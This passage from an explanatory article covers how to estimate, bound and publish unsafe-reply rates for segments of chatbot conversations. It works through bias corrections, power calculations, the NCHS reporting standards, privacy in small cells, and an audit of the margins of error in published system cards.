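The usual confidence interval for the worst segment doesn't reveal this bias. If that segment has 10 failures, its Wilson interval runs from 5.5% to 17.4%, which excludes the true rate. The worst segment has at least 10 failures in 68% of such evaluations, so its nominal 95% interval contains the true rate only about a third of the time. The bias is smaller when segments have more conversations, or when one is clearly worse than the others.

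Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, examined six ways of summarizing differences between groups, including the largest gap, the ratio of highest to lowest, and the variance. All six overstated the true differences. In simulations that divided 5,000 people evenly among 5 to 150 groups, the overstatement grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore appear to vary more by language than by age just because there are more languages than age bands.

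For the variance, the size of the bias is known. With *K* groups, where group *k* has observed rate *Y<sub>k</sub>*, true rate *μ<sub>k</sub>* and standard error *σ<sub>k</sub>*,

$$E[\mathrm{Var}(Y)]=\mathrm{Var}(\mu)+\frac{1}{K}\sum_k\sigma_k^2$$

In the example of 40 equal segments, the last term is 4.75 squared points, so the rates appear to have a standard deviation of 2.2 points when the true standard deviation is zero. Subtracting an estimate of that term removes the bias, as in the earlier calculation of the between-segment variance.

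Bootstrapping the corrected figure brings the bias back, because each resample adds a second layer of sampling error to the one already in the data. Lum and colleagues therefore subtract roughly twice as much within each resample:

$$(\hat\sigma_k^{*})^2=\left(2-\frac{1}{n_k}\right)\frac{Y_k^*(1-Y_k^*)}{n_k}$$

Here *Y<sub>k</sub>*\* is the group's rate in the resample. The next table shows how often 95% bootstrap intervals contained the true variance, with 100 groups averaging 50 people each.

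| True rates | Group sizes | No correction | Single correction | Double correction |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Equal | Equal | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Equal | Unequal | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Different | Equal | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Different | Unequal | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

Lum and colleagues also tested an income classifier on US census data, where the smallest of eight age groups made up 0.1% of the test set. Without the correction, the share of high earners that the classifier identified seemed to vary by race and by age, and the intervals for both estimates of variation excluded zero. With the double correction, both intervals included zero.

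The double correction measures how much segments vary overall, but it doesn't identify the worst one or correct its rate. Shrinkage reduces extreme estimates, but it can also hide a segment that really is extreme. A fresh random sample from the worst-looking segment gives an unbiased rate if the evaluator excludes the conversations used to select that segment.

### Bounds that hold for every segment

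Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, developed a bootstrap for making claims about many groups at once. It resamples the data several hundred times and recalculates every group's difference from a target, such as the overall error rate. For each resample, it records only the largest estimation error across all the groups. The 95th percentile of these largest errors determines the bounds for every group, so the bounds are all correct at once in about 95% of large samples. Unlike Bonferroni's correction, the method accounts for overlap between groups, such as teenagers and teenagers in crisis.

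The largest error would usually come from a very small group, because small groups have erratic results. Cherian and Candès therefore scale each group's error by the group's size before taking the maximum, then reverse the scaling. Their first version produced bounds too wide to be useful for all but the largest groups. An improved version gives practical bounds for groups above a chosen share of the data, which they set at 1%.

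In one simulation with a 90% target, the improved bounds held for all groups at once in 84% of trials with 100 observations and 88% with 1,600. With 100 observations, they confirmed good performance in 15% of the groups that had it, compared with 4% for the first version. With 1,600, they confirmed it in 74%, compared with 38%. The method assumes a simple random sample, so an evaluator who oversampled would have to resample within segments and apply the weights.

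Cherian and Candès use a looser standard for raising alarms than for certifying that a group is safe, because they consider a false alarm less harmful than a false certificate. For alarms they limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of flagged groups that are flagged wrongly. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest and comparing each with its own threshold. With 40 segments and a 10% limit, the thresholds are 0.25% for the smallest p-value, 0.5% for the next, and so on up to 10%. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is at or below its threshold, then flags that segment and every segment earlier in the order.

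They applied this to COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether criminal defendants will reoffend, using data on 6,781 people. They looked for groups whose false positive rate was more than five percentage points above average. Earlier work had found that this rate was higher for Black defendants than for white ones. They traced that disparity to younger Black defendants, and flagged nearly every group under 25.

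### What a test on a small segment can detect

Statistical power is the chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size. Suppose one of the 40 segments has a true failure rate of 10%, and the evaluator tests each segment against a known average of 5%. With 100 conversations per segment, an exact test at the usual 5% significance level detects the bad segment 42% of the time. Bonferroni's correction reduces false alarms across the 40 tests, but it also lowers the power to 12%, so the evaluator would miss the bad segment in about seven out of eight evaluations.

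An approximate sample size for a chosen power is

$$n=\frac{\left(z_\alpha\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+z_\beta\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}\right)^2}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

where *p*₀ is the average rate, *p*₁ is the rate the evaluator wants to detect, *z<sub>α</sub>* is the multiplier for the interval, and *z<sub>β</sub>* is 0.84 for 80% power. Detecting 10% against 5% takes about 185 conversations per segment without the correction and 365 with it.

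Tests can miss even large gaps when groups are small. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* simulated a model that correctly identified 85% of positive cases in the reference group but only 70% in certain small groups. A test detected this gap in about 9% of groups designed to have 5 positive cases, 52% of those with 30, and 95% of those with 120.

Ferrara and colleagues describe a "no-power" zone, where a group is too small for any result to be significant. If 90% of all people receive an unfavorable decision, even a group whose members are all rejected needs at least 35 members before a test can show that it fares worse. Likewise, a segment with no failures needs at least 45 conversations before the exact limit can show that it is safer than an average failure rate of 8%.

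Far fewer conversations can be enough to flag a segment as worse than average. If the average failure rate is 1%, two failures in ten conversations are statistically significant. But a segment with a true failure rate of 8% would produce two or more failures in only 19% of samples that size, so the lack of a flag is weak evidence that a segment is no worse than average.

Anterior's evaluation therefore treats a comparison with less than 80% power as inconclusive, not as evidence of equal treatment. This rule also affects incentives, because a developer who passes whenever a test finds no significant gap can pass more easily by collecting less data. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes metrics built from hypothesis tests and reports that they encourage developers to collect more data. In a safety evaluation, requiring the upper limit of a segment's unsafe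 rate to fall below a threshold similarly encourages data collection, because a segment with too few conversations fails by default.

### Following up a noisy alarm

An evaluator who can sample more conversations can limit both false alarms and missed failures by testing in two stages. They can use a loose threshold to choose which segments to sample again, then a strict test on the new data to choose which ones to report.

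In the example where 39 segments have a 5% failure rate and one has a 10% rate, the evaluator could grade 100 conversations from each segment, then draw 400 new ones from every segment with at least eight failures. That threshold would flag the bad segment 79% of the time and would also flag about five ordinary ones. The final test would use only the new conversations and apply Bonferroni's correction for the number of flagged segments.

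| Plan | Total labels | Chance of detecting the bad segment |
|---|---:|---:|
| 100 conversations per segment | 4,000 | 12% |
| 158 conversations per segment | 6,320 | 23% |
| 100 per segment, then 400 new ones from each flagged segment | about 6,300 | about 71% |

All three plans keep the chance of any false report at 5% or less. The two-stage plan is far better for the same number of labels because it uses the additional labels where a problem is most likely. It also gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate for each flagged segment.

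Some segments are too rare to sample again. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* recommends treating such a segment as unresolved, and suggests merging it with similar segments or adopting safeguards that don't depend on statistical significance. If there is reason to suspect harm, it recommends examining how the system reaches its decisions. If a chatbot gave three unsafe replies in 20 conversations in a rare language, for example, the evaluator could read those replies and check whether the safety filter works in that language at all.

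## Publishing segment results and checking those of others

A results table should show readers how much evidence each segment's rate rests on. This one covers the running example.

| Segment | Traffic share | Graded | Unsafe | Effective size | Unsafe rate | 95% interval | Method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| General chat | 95% | 1,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 0.5% to 1.8% | Wilson |
| Health advice | 4% | 1,000 | 30 | 1,000 | 3.0% | 2.1% to 4.3% | Wilson |
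| Crisis conversations | 1% | 1,000 | 80 | 1,000 | 8.0% | 6.5% to 9.8% | Wilson |
| All traffic | 100% | 3,000 | 120 | 1,265 | 1.15% | 0.6% to 1.9% | Weighted, Korn-Graubard |

The last row needs an explanation, because readers who divide 120 by 3,000 will get 4%. Its interval reaches slightly higher than the normal formula's 1.74%, since most of the estimate depends on ten failures in general chat. A note under the table could read:

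> We drew 1,000 conversations at random from each segment's logs, and an AI model graded one reply in each. Rates are per conversation, and we weighted the overall rate by each segment's share of traffic. The intervals cover sampling error but not grading errors.

### One margin for every segment

Suppose the evaluator had instead published this summary:

> The chatbot gave unsafe replies in 1.15% of conversations. The rate was 1% in general chat, 3% in health advice and 8% in crisis conversations (margin of error ±0.6 points).

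All the rates are correct, and ±0.6 percentage points is the right margin for the overall rate and about right for general chat. But a reader would also apply it to the crisis rate and conclude that the rate lies between 7.4% and 8.6%. An interval that narrow would contain the true crisis rate only about half the time. The overall margin understates the uncertainty even more for smaller segments. If 8 of 100 crisis conversations with teenagers were unsafe, the Wilson interval would run from 4.1% to 15.0%.

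The corrected summary is only a little longer:

> The chatbot gave unsafe replies in an estimated 1.15% of conversations (95% interval 0.6% to 1.9%). The rate was 1.0% in general chat (0.5% to 1.8%), 3.0% in health advice (2.1% to 4.3%) and 8.0% in crisis conversations (6.5% to 9.8%).

### The US standards for publishing a proportion

Statistical agencies have long had to decide which small-group results to print. Parker, Talih and Malec (2017), in *National Center for Health Statistics Data Presentation Standards for Proportions*, describe the rules of the National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), the part of the CDC that publishes US health surveys:

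1. Withhold the result if the sample size or the effective sample size is below 30.
2. Otherwise, compute a 95% Clopper-Pearson interval, or a Korn-Graubard interval for a complex survey.
3. Withhold the result if the interval is at least 30 percentage points wide.
4. Publish it if the interval is no more than 5 points wide.
5. For widths in between, publish only if the width is at most 130% of the estimated rate.

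An official still reviews a rate that passes these tests if it is exactly 0% or 100%, or if it comes from a clustered sample with fewer than eight degrees of freedom. The degrees of freedom are roughly the number of clusters minus the number of separately sampled groups. With so few clusters, the variance estimate is itself too uncertain to trust. NCHS's *Reliability of Estimates*, a tutorial for survey users, warns that most software overstates the degrees of freedom for a subgroup that is missing from some clusters. An evaluator who samples users should therefore count as clusters only the users with conversations in the segment.

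The rules use two measures of width because relative width alone is too strict for very small rates and too lenient for large ones. The next table shows the results of applying the rules to examples from earlier sections.

| Result | Interval | Width | Width relative to the rate | Outcome |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 unsafe in 25 | 0% to 13.7% | 13.7 points | undefined | Withhold, sample too small |
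| 2 unsafe in 30 | 0.8% to 22.1% | 21.3 points | 319% | Withhold, interval too wide |
| 8 unsafe in 100 | 3.5% to 15.2% | 11.6 points | 145% | Withhold, interval too wide |
| 80 unsafe in 1,000 | 6.4% to 9.9% | 3.5 points | 43% | Publish |
| All teenagers, weighted rate 1.15% | 0.1% to 4.9% | 4.8 points | about 420% | Publish |

Five more conversations wouldn't be enough for the segment with no failures to reach the review stage. A segment with no failures can reach it only if its interval is at most 5 percentage points wide, which takes 72 conversations.

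The last row shows that these thresholds fit rare safety failures poorly. The teenagers' true rate could be anywhere from 0.1% to nearly 50 times that, but the result passes because the interval is narrow in percentage points. A 5-point interval is precise for the share of adults who are overweight, but very imprecise for a failure that should almost never happen.

The rules also treat a rate and its complement differently. For 2 unsafe replies in 30, "6.7% unsafe" fails but "93.3% safe" passes, because the same 21.3-point interval is 23% of the larger percentage. NCHS allows the larger percentage to appear with a footnote that its complement may be unreliable. Safety evaluators should apply any such test to the failure rate, or a developer could get around it by reporting the share of safe replies.

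### Withholding, merging or publishing a wide interval

The argument for withholding a segment's result is that readers repeat rates without their intervals. "No unsafe replies in 25 conversations" can easily become "0% unsafe" in a news report or a procurement document. But if the row is missing, readers may assume that the evaluator tested the segment and found nothing wrong, or may never learn that the segment exists. Withholding also deprives others of evidence they could use. If five evaluators each published counts from 30 comparable conversations, readers could pool them into a sample of 150.

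A rule based on the width of the interval can also bias the published results. Suppose a segment has 100 conversations and a true unsafe rate of 8%. Under the NCHS rules, 9 failures are too few to publish and 10 are enough. About 28% of samples would contain 10 or more, and the published rates from those samples would average 11.4%. A reader who saw only published results would therefore overestimate how unsafe such segments are.

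NCHS needs strict rules partly because many of its large reports have no room for intervals and nobody can examine thousands of estimates individually. For shorter reports, Parker and colleagues allow analysts to publish a result that fails the standards if they can justify it and mark it as unreliable. According to the tutorial, outside analysts should consider the principles but don't have to use the thresholds.

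Most safety evaluations have few enough segments to report an interval for each one. The better default is therefore to publish the counts and interval for every planned segment, unless privacy prevents it, and to leave small segments' rates out of headlines and rankings. The evaluator should set the minimum size for including a rate there before seeing the results. Basing that minimum on the number of conversations avoids favoring high or low rates and makes it harder to drop an embarrassing segment by calling it too small. For example, a row could read "0 of 25 unsafe, compatible with rates up to 13.7%, too few to assess".

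Merging segments is another option, and NCHS recommends combining age groups or survey years to get adequate samples. It may take more merging than expected. If the evaluator sampled two segments at the same rate and found 0 unsafe results in 25 and 2 in 30, together they have 2 in 55. The interval is 0.4% to 12.5%, and its width is about 330% of the rate, still above the 130% limit. For segments with unsafe rates of 5% to 10%, meeting that limit requires ten or eleven unsafe results.

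Merging segments makes most sense when the evaluator expects failures in each to have the same cause, such as a safety filter that handles two closely related languages in the same way. The evaluator should choose the groups before seeing the outcomes, weight them if their sampling rates differ, and list the original counts in an appendix. The evaluator can also combine several months of results if the system didn't change during that time.

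### Privacy in very small cells

Privacy needs a separate check. The NCHS standards apply only to results that have already met the agency's confidentiality requirements, and a wide interval doesn't protect people's privacy if the exact counts are published with it.

Suppose a company publishes a report that three conversations from one year group at a school involved suicidal thoughts. Staff might guess who the students were, even without names. The risk is greatest when the evaluator grades every conversation, since a random sample leaves some doubt about whether a particular person is in it. Evaluations that use only invented prompts don't have this problem.

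Removing the row may not be enough. If the table gives a total of 40 crisis conversations and shows 22 and 15 for the other two year groups, anyone can subtract to find the missing three. The evaluator has to hide a second row, withhold the total, or merge the small group with another. The evaluator should also note in the table when a gap is there for privacy, so that readers don't mistake it for a lack of testing.

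### What developers disclose in system cards

A system card is a developer's description of a model and its test results. The segments in these cards are mostly topics. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, has separate sections on child safety, suicide and self-harm, eating disorders, political bias, and factual honesty in several languages. Anthropic also built harder versions of some safeguard tests because models were close to the maximum score on the old ones. A test that almost every reply passes can't reveal much about differences between segments.

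For many dangerous-capability tests in that card, Anthropic reports the highest score achieved by any version of the model from the training process. The maximum of several noisy scores tends to be too high, for the same reason that the worst of 40 segments looks worse than it is. Here the bias is cautious because it overstates the danger, but the same selection would be misleading for a score where higher is better.

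Anthropic also keeps a dated list of corrections at the front of the card. In March 2026, it lowered the model's score on a web-search test from 83.97% to 83.73% after finding three unintended solutions. It explained that it had marked these as wrong without rerunning the test. Such a record matters even more for segment tables than for headline scores, because changing three labels can shift a result based on 30 conversations by 10 percentage points.

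Readers can calculate a margin of error themselves if a report gives the number of conversations. For example, OpenAI tested GPT-5 on self-harm and suicide in more than 1,000 conversations and found a compliance rate of 91%. If those conversations were independent, the margin of error would be about 1.8 points when generalizing to other conversations chosen the same way.

Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1 is older and shorter, and gives less detail on segments. Anthropic ran its single-reply safety tests in English only. For child safety, the addendum reports performance "comparable to that of Claude Opus 4" without giving a rate, a sample size or an interval, so readers can't tell how large a difference the test could have detected.

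The addendum gives more detail about its automated audit, in which another AI model tried to draw out bad behavior in simulated conversations. Anthropic produced 1,160 transcripts per model, four from each of 290 starting scenarios. It cautions that absolute scores depend heavily on the choice of scenarios and shouldn't be relied upon. If scores for transcripts from the same scenario had a correlation of 0.3, the 1,160 transcripts would provide about as much information about other scenarios as 611 independent ones. The error bars are bootstrap intervals, but Anthropic doesn't specify whether it resampled scenarios or individual transcripts.

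### Auditing a published margin

The main safety result in the addendum is a good exercise. Anthropic tested how often each model responded harmlessly to requests that violate its policies, in standard mode and with extended thinking, where the model reasons longer before replying.

| Mode | Harmless replies, Opus 4 | Harmless replies, Opus 4.1 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | 96.88% (±0.65) | 98.45% (±0.46) |
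| Extended thinking | 97.67% (±0.56) | 99.06% (±0.36) |
| Overall | 97.27% (±0.43) | 98.76% (±0.29) |

The table gives no sample sizes and doesn't define the ± figures. If they are 95% margins from the textbook formula, solving that formula for sample size gives about 2,800 responses in each mode and 5,600 overall for Opus 4.1.

The overall rate is the plain average of the two modes. For independent results, the margin of that average is half the square root of the sum of the squared margins:

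$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.46^2+0.36^2}=0.29$$

The same calculation gives 0.43 for Opus 4, again matching the published figure. Anthropic's overall margins are therefore as expected if the two modes' results were independent.

Whether they were independent depends on the prompts, and Anthropic doesn't state in the addendum whether both modes received the same ones. If they did, a prompt that defeats the model in one mode is more likely to defeat it in the other. With a correlation *ρ* between the two estimates, the margin becomes

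$$\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{0.46^2+0.36^2+2\rho\,(0.46)(0.36)}$$

| Correlation | Margin for the overall rate | Margin for the difference between modes |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.29 points | 0.58 points |
| 0.5 | 0.36 points | 0.42 points |
| 1 | 0.41 points | 0.10 points |

Shared prompts would therefore make the overall rate less certain than the addendum suggests, but the comparison between modes more precise. Extended thinking scored 0.61 points higher than standard mode. If each mode was tested on independent prompts, the interval for that difference is 0.03 to 1.19 points, which barely excludes zero. If the prompts were shared and the two modes' results had a correlation of 0.5, the interval is 0.19 to 1.03 points.

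This correction matters only for claims about prompts beyond the test set. For claims about the test prompts alone, separate runs in the two modes are independent even if they use the same prompts, though the textbook formula would usually overstate the margins of error.

None of this undermines Anthropic's conclusion that Opus 4.1 refuses harmful requests more reliably than Opus 4. The improvement is 1.49 points, and its margin of error would be about 0.73 points even if each model's two modes were perfectly correlated and the two models' results were independent of each other.

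The weighting of the modes could matter more to a user, because a plain average treats them as equally common. If 90% of real requests used standard mode, the weighted rate would be 98.51%, with a margin of about 0.42 percentage points, assuming the results are independent. That rate would still describe performance on a test set, not on real traffic.

The overall margin also gives very little information about any single topic. If one policy area made up 1% of the test, it would have about 56 responses across both modes. If none were harmful, the exact upper limit on the rate of harmful responses would be 6.4%, assuming the 56 responses were independent. If they came from 28 prompts that always had the same outcome in both modes, the limit would be 12.3%.

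In Anthropic's tests for unnecessary refusals, Opus 4.1 with extended thinking refused 0.04% (±0.10) of harmless requests. Taken literally, that range includes negative refusal rates. Printing the lower and upper limits from a Wilson or exact interval would avoid this.

### NIST's draft and the EU code

Official guidance on reporting is recent and mostly voluntary. In January 2026, NIST released NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments until March 31. One of the draft's three parts covers analysis and reporting. It recommends that evaluators quantify uncertainty with confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark tested (Smith, 2026, *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*).

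Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) gives more detail. The draft distinguishes variation in a model's replies from variation in the evaluator's sample of test items, and NIST AI 800-3 develops this distinction into separate intervals. The draft also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual test items alongside the totals. Readers could then calculate a rate and interval for any topic or language that the items identify, though they would also need the weights and the user or prompt behind each item to get the interval right.

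The Princeton researchers want NIST to go further. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and argue that average accuracy doesn't show whether a system fails on the same tasks every time or on different ones. They recommend publishing how much each task's results vary between runs, as well as worst-case outcomes and the severity of failures. For a safety segment, severity can matter as much as the failure rate. Two segments could both have an 8% unsafe rate, one because responses left out helpline numbers and the other because they gave instructions for self-harm.

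*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft and offers guidance for outside evaluators. The network's members include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. The guidance does not cover how to interpret results, or tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, which would include most of the unsafe rates discussed here. Its advice to check an automated grader against human judgments on a representative sample still applies to those rates. For segment results, that means a representative sample of each segment.

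According to the same document, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets three standards that evaluations must meet: internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. They appear in Appendix 3 of its chapter on safety and security. External validity means that test results carry over to real-world conditions, which may be true for a system's average user but not for a rare group. These standards alone don't determine how precise a subgroup's result should be, so an evaluator who claims external validity for a segment should publish that segment's sample size and interval.

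### Questions to ask about a published segment result

1. How many conversations did the evaluator grade in this segment, and how many were unsafe? If the report gives only a rate *p* and a margin *m*, 3.84*p*(1 − *p*)/*m*² gives a rough effective size.
2. Does the interval belong to the segment, or did the evaluator copy it from the whole sample?
3. Did the conversations come from a random sample of real use, or from complaints, red teaming or deliberately hard prompts?
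4. Do several results come from the same user, prompt or translated question, and does the interval allow for this?
5. If there is an overall rate, does it weight each segment by its traffic share?
6. How often did the grader make mistakes in this segment, as opposed to the whole sample?
7. Does the rate use only the segment's own labels, or does it borrow from other segments?
8. Did the evaluator choose the segments before seeing the results, and does the report account for any that are missing?
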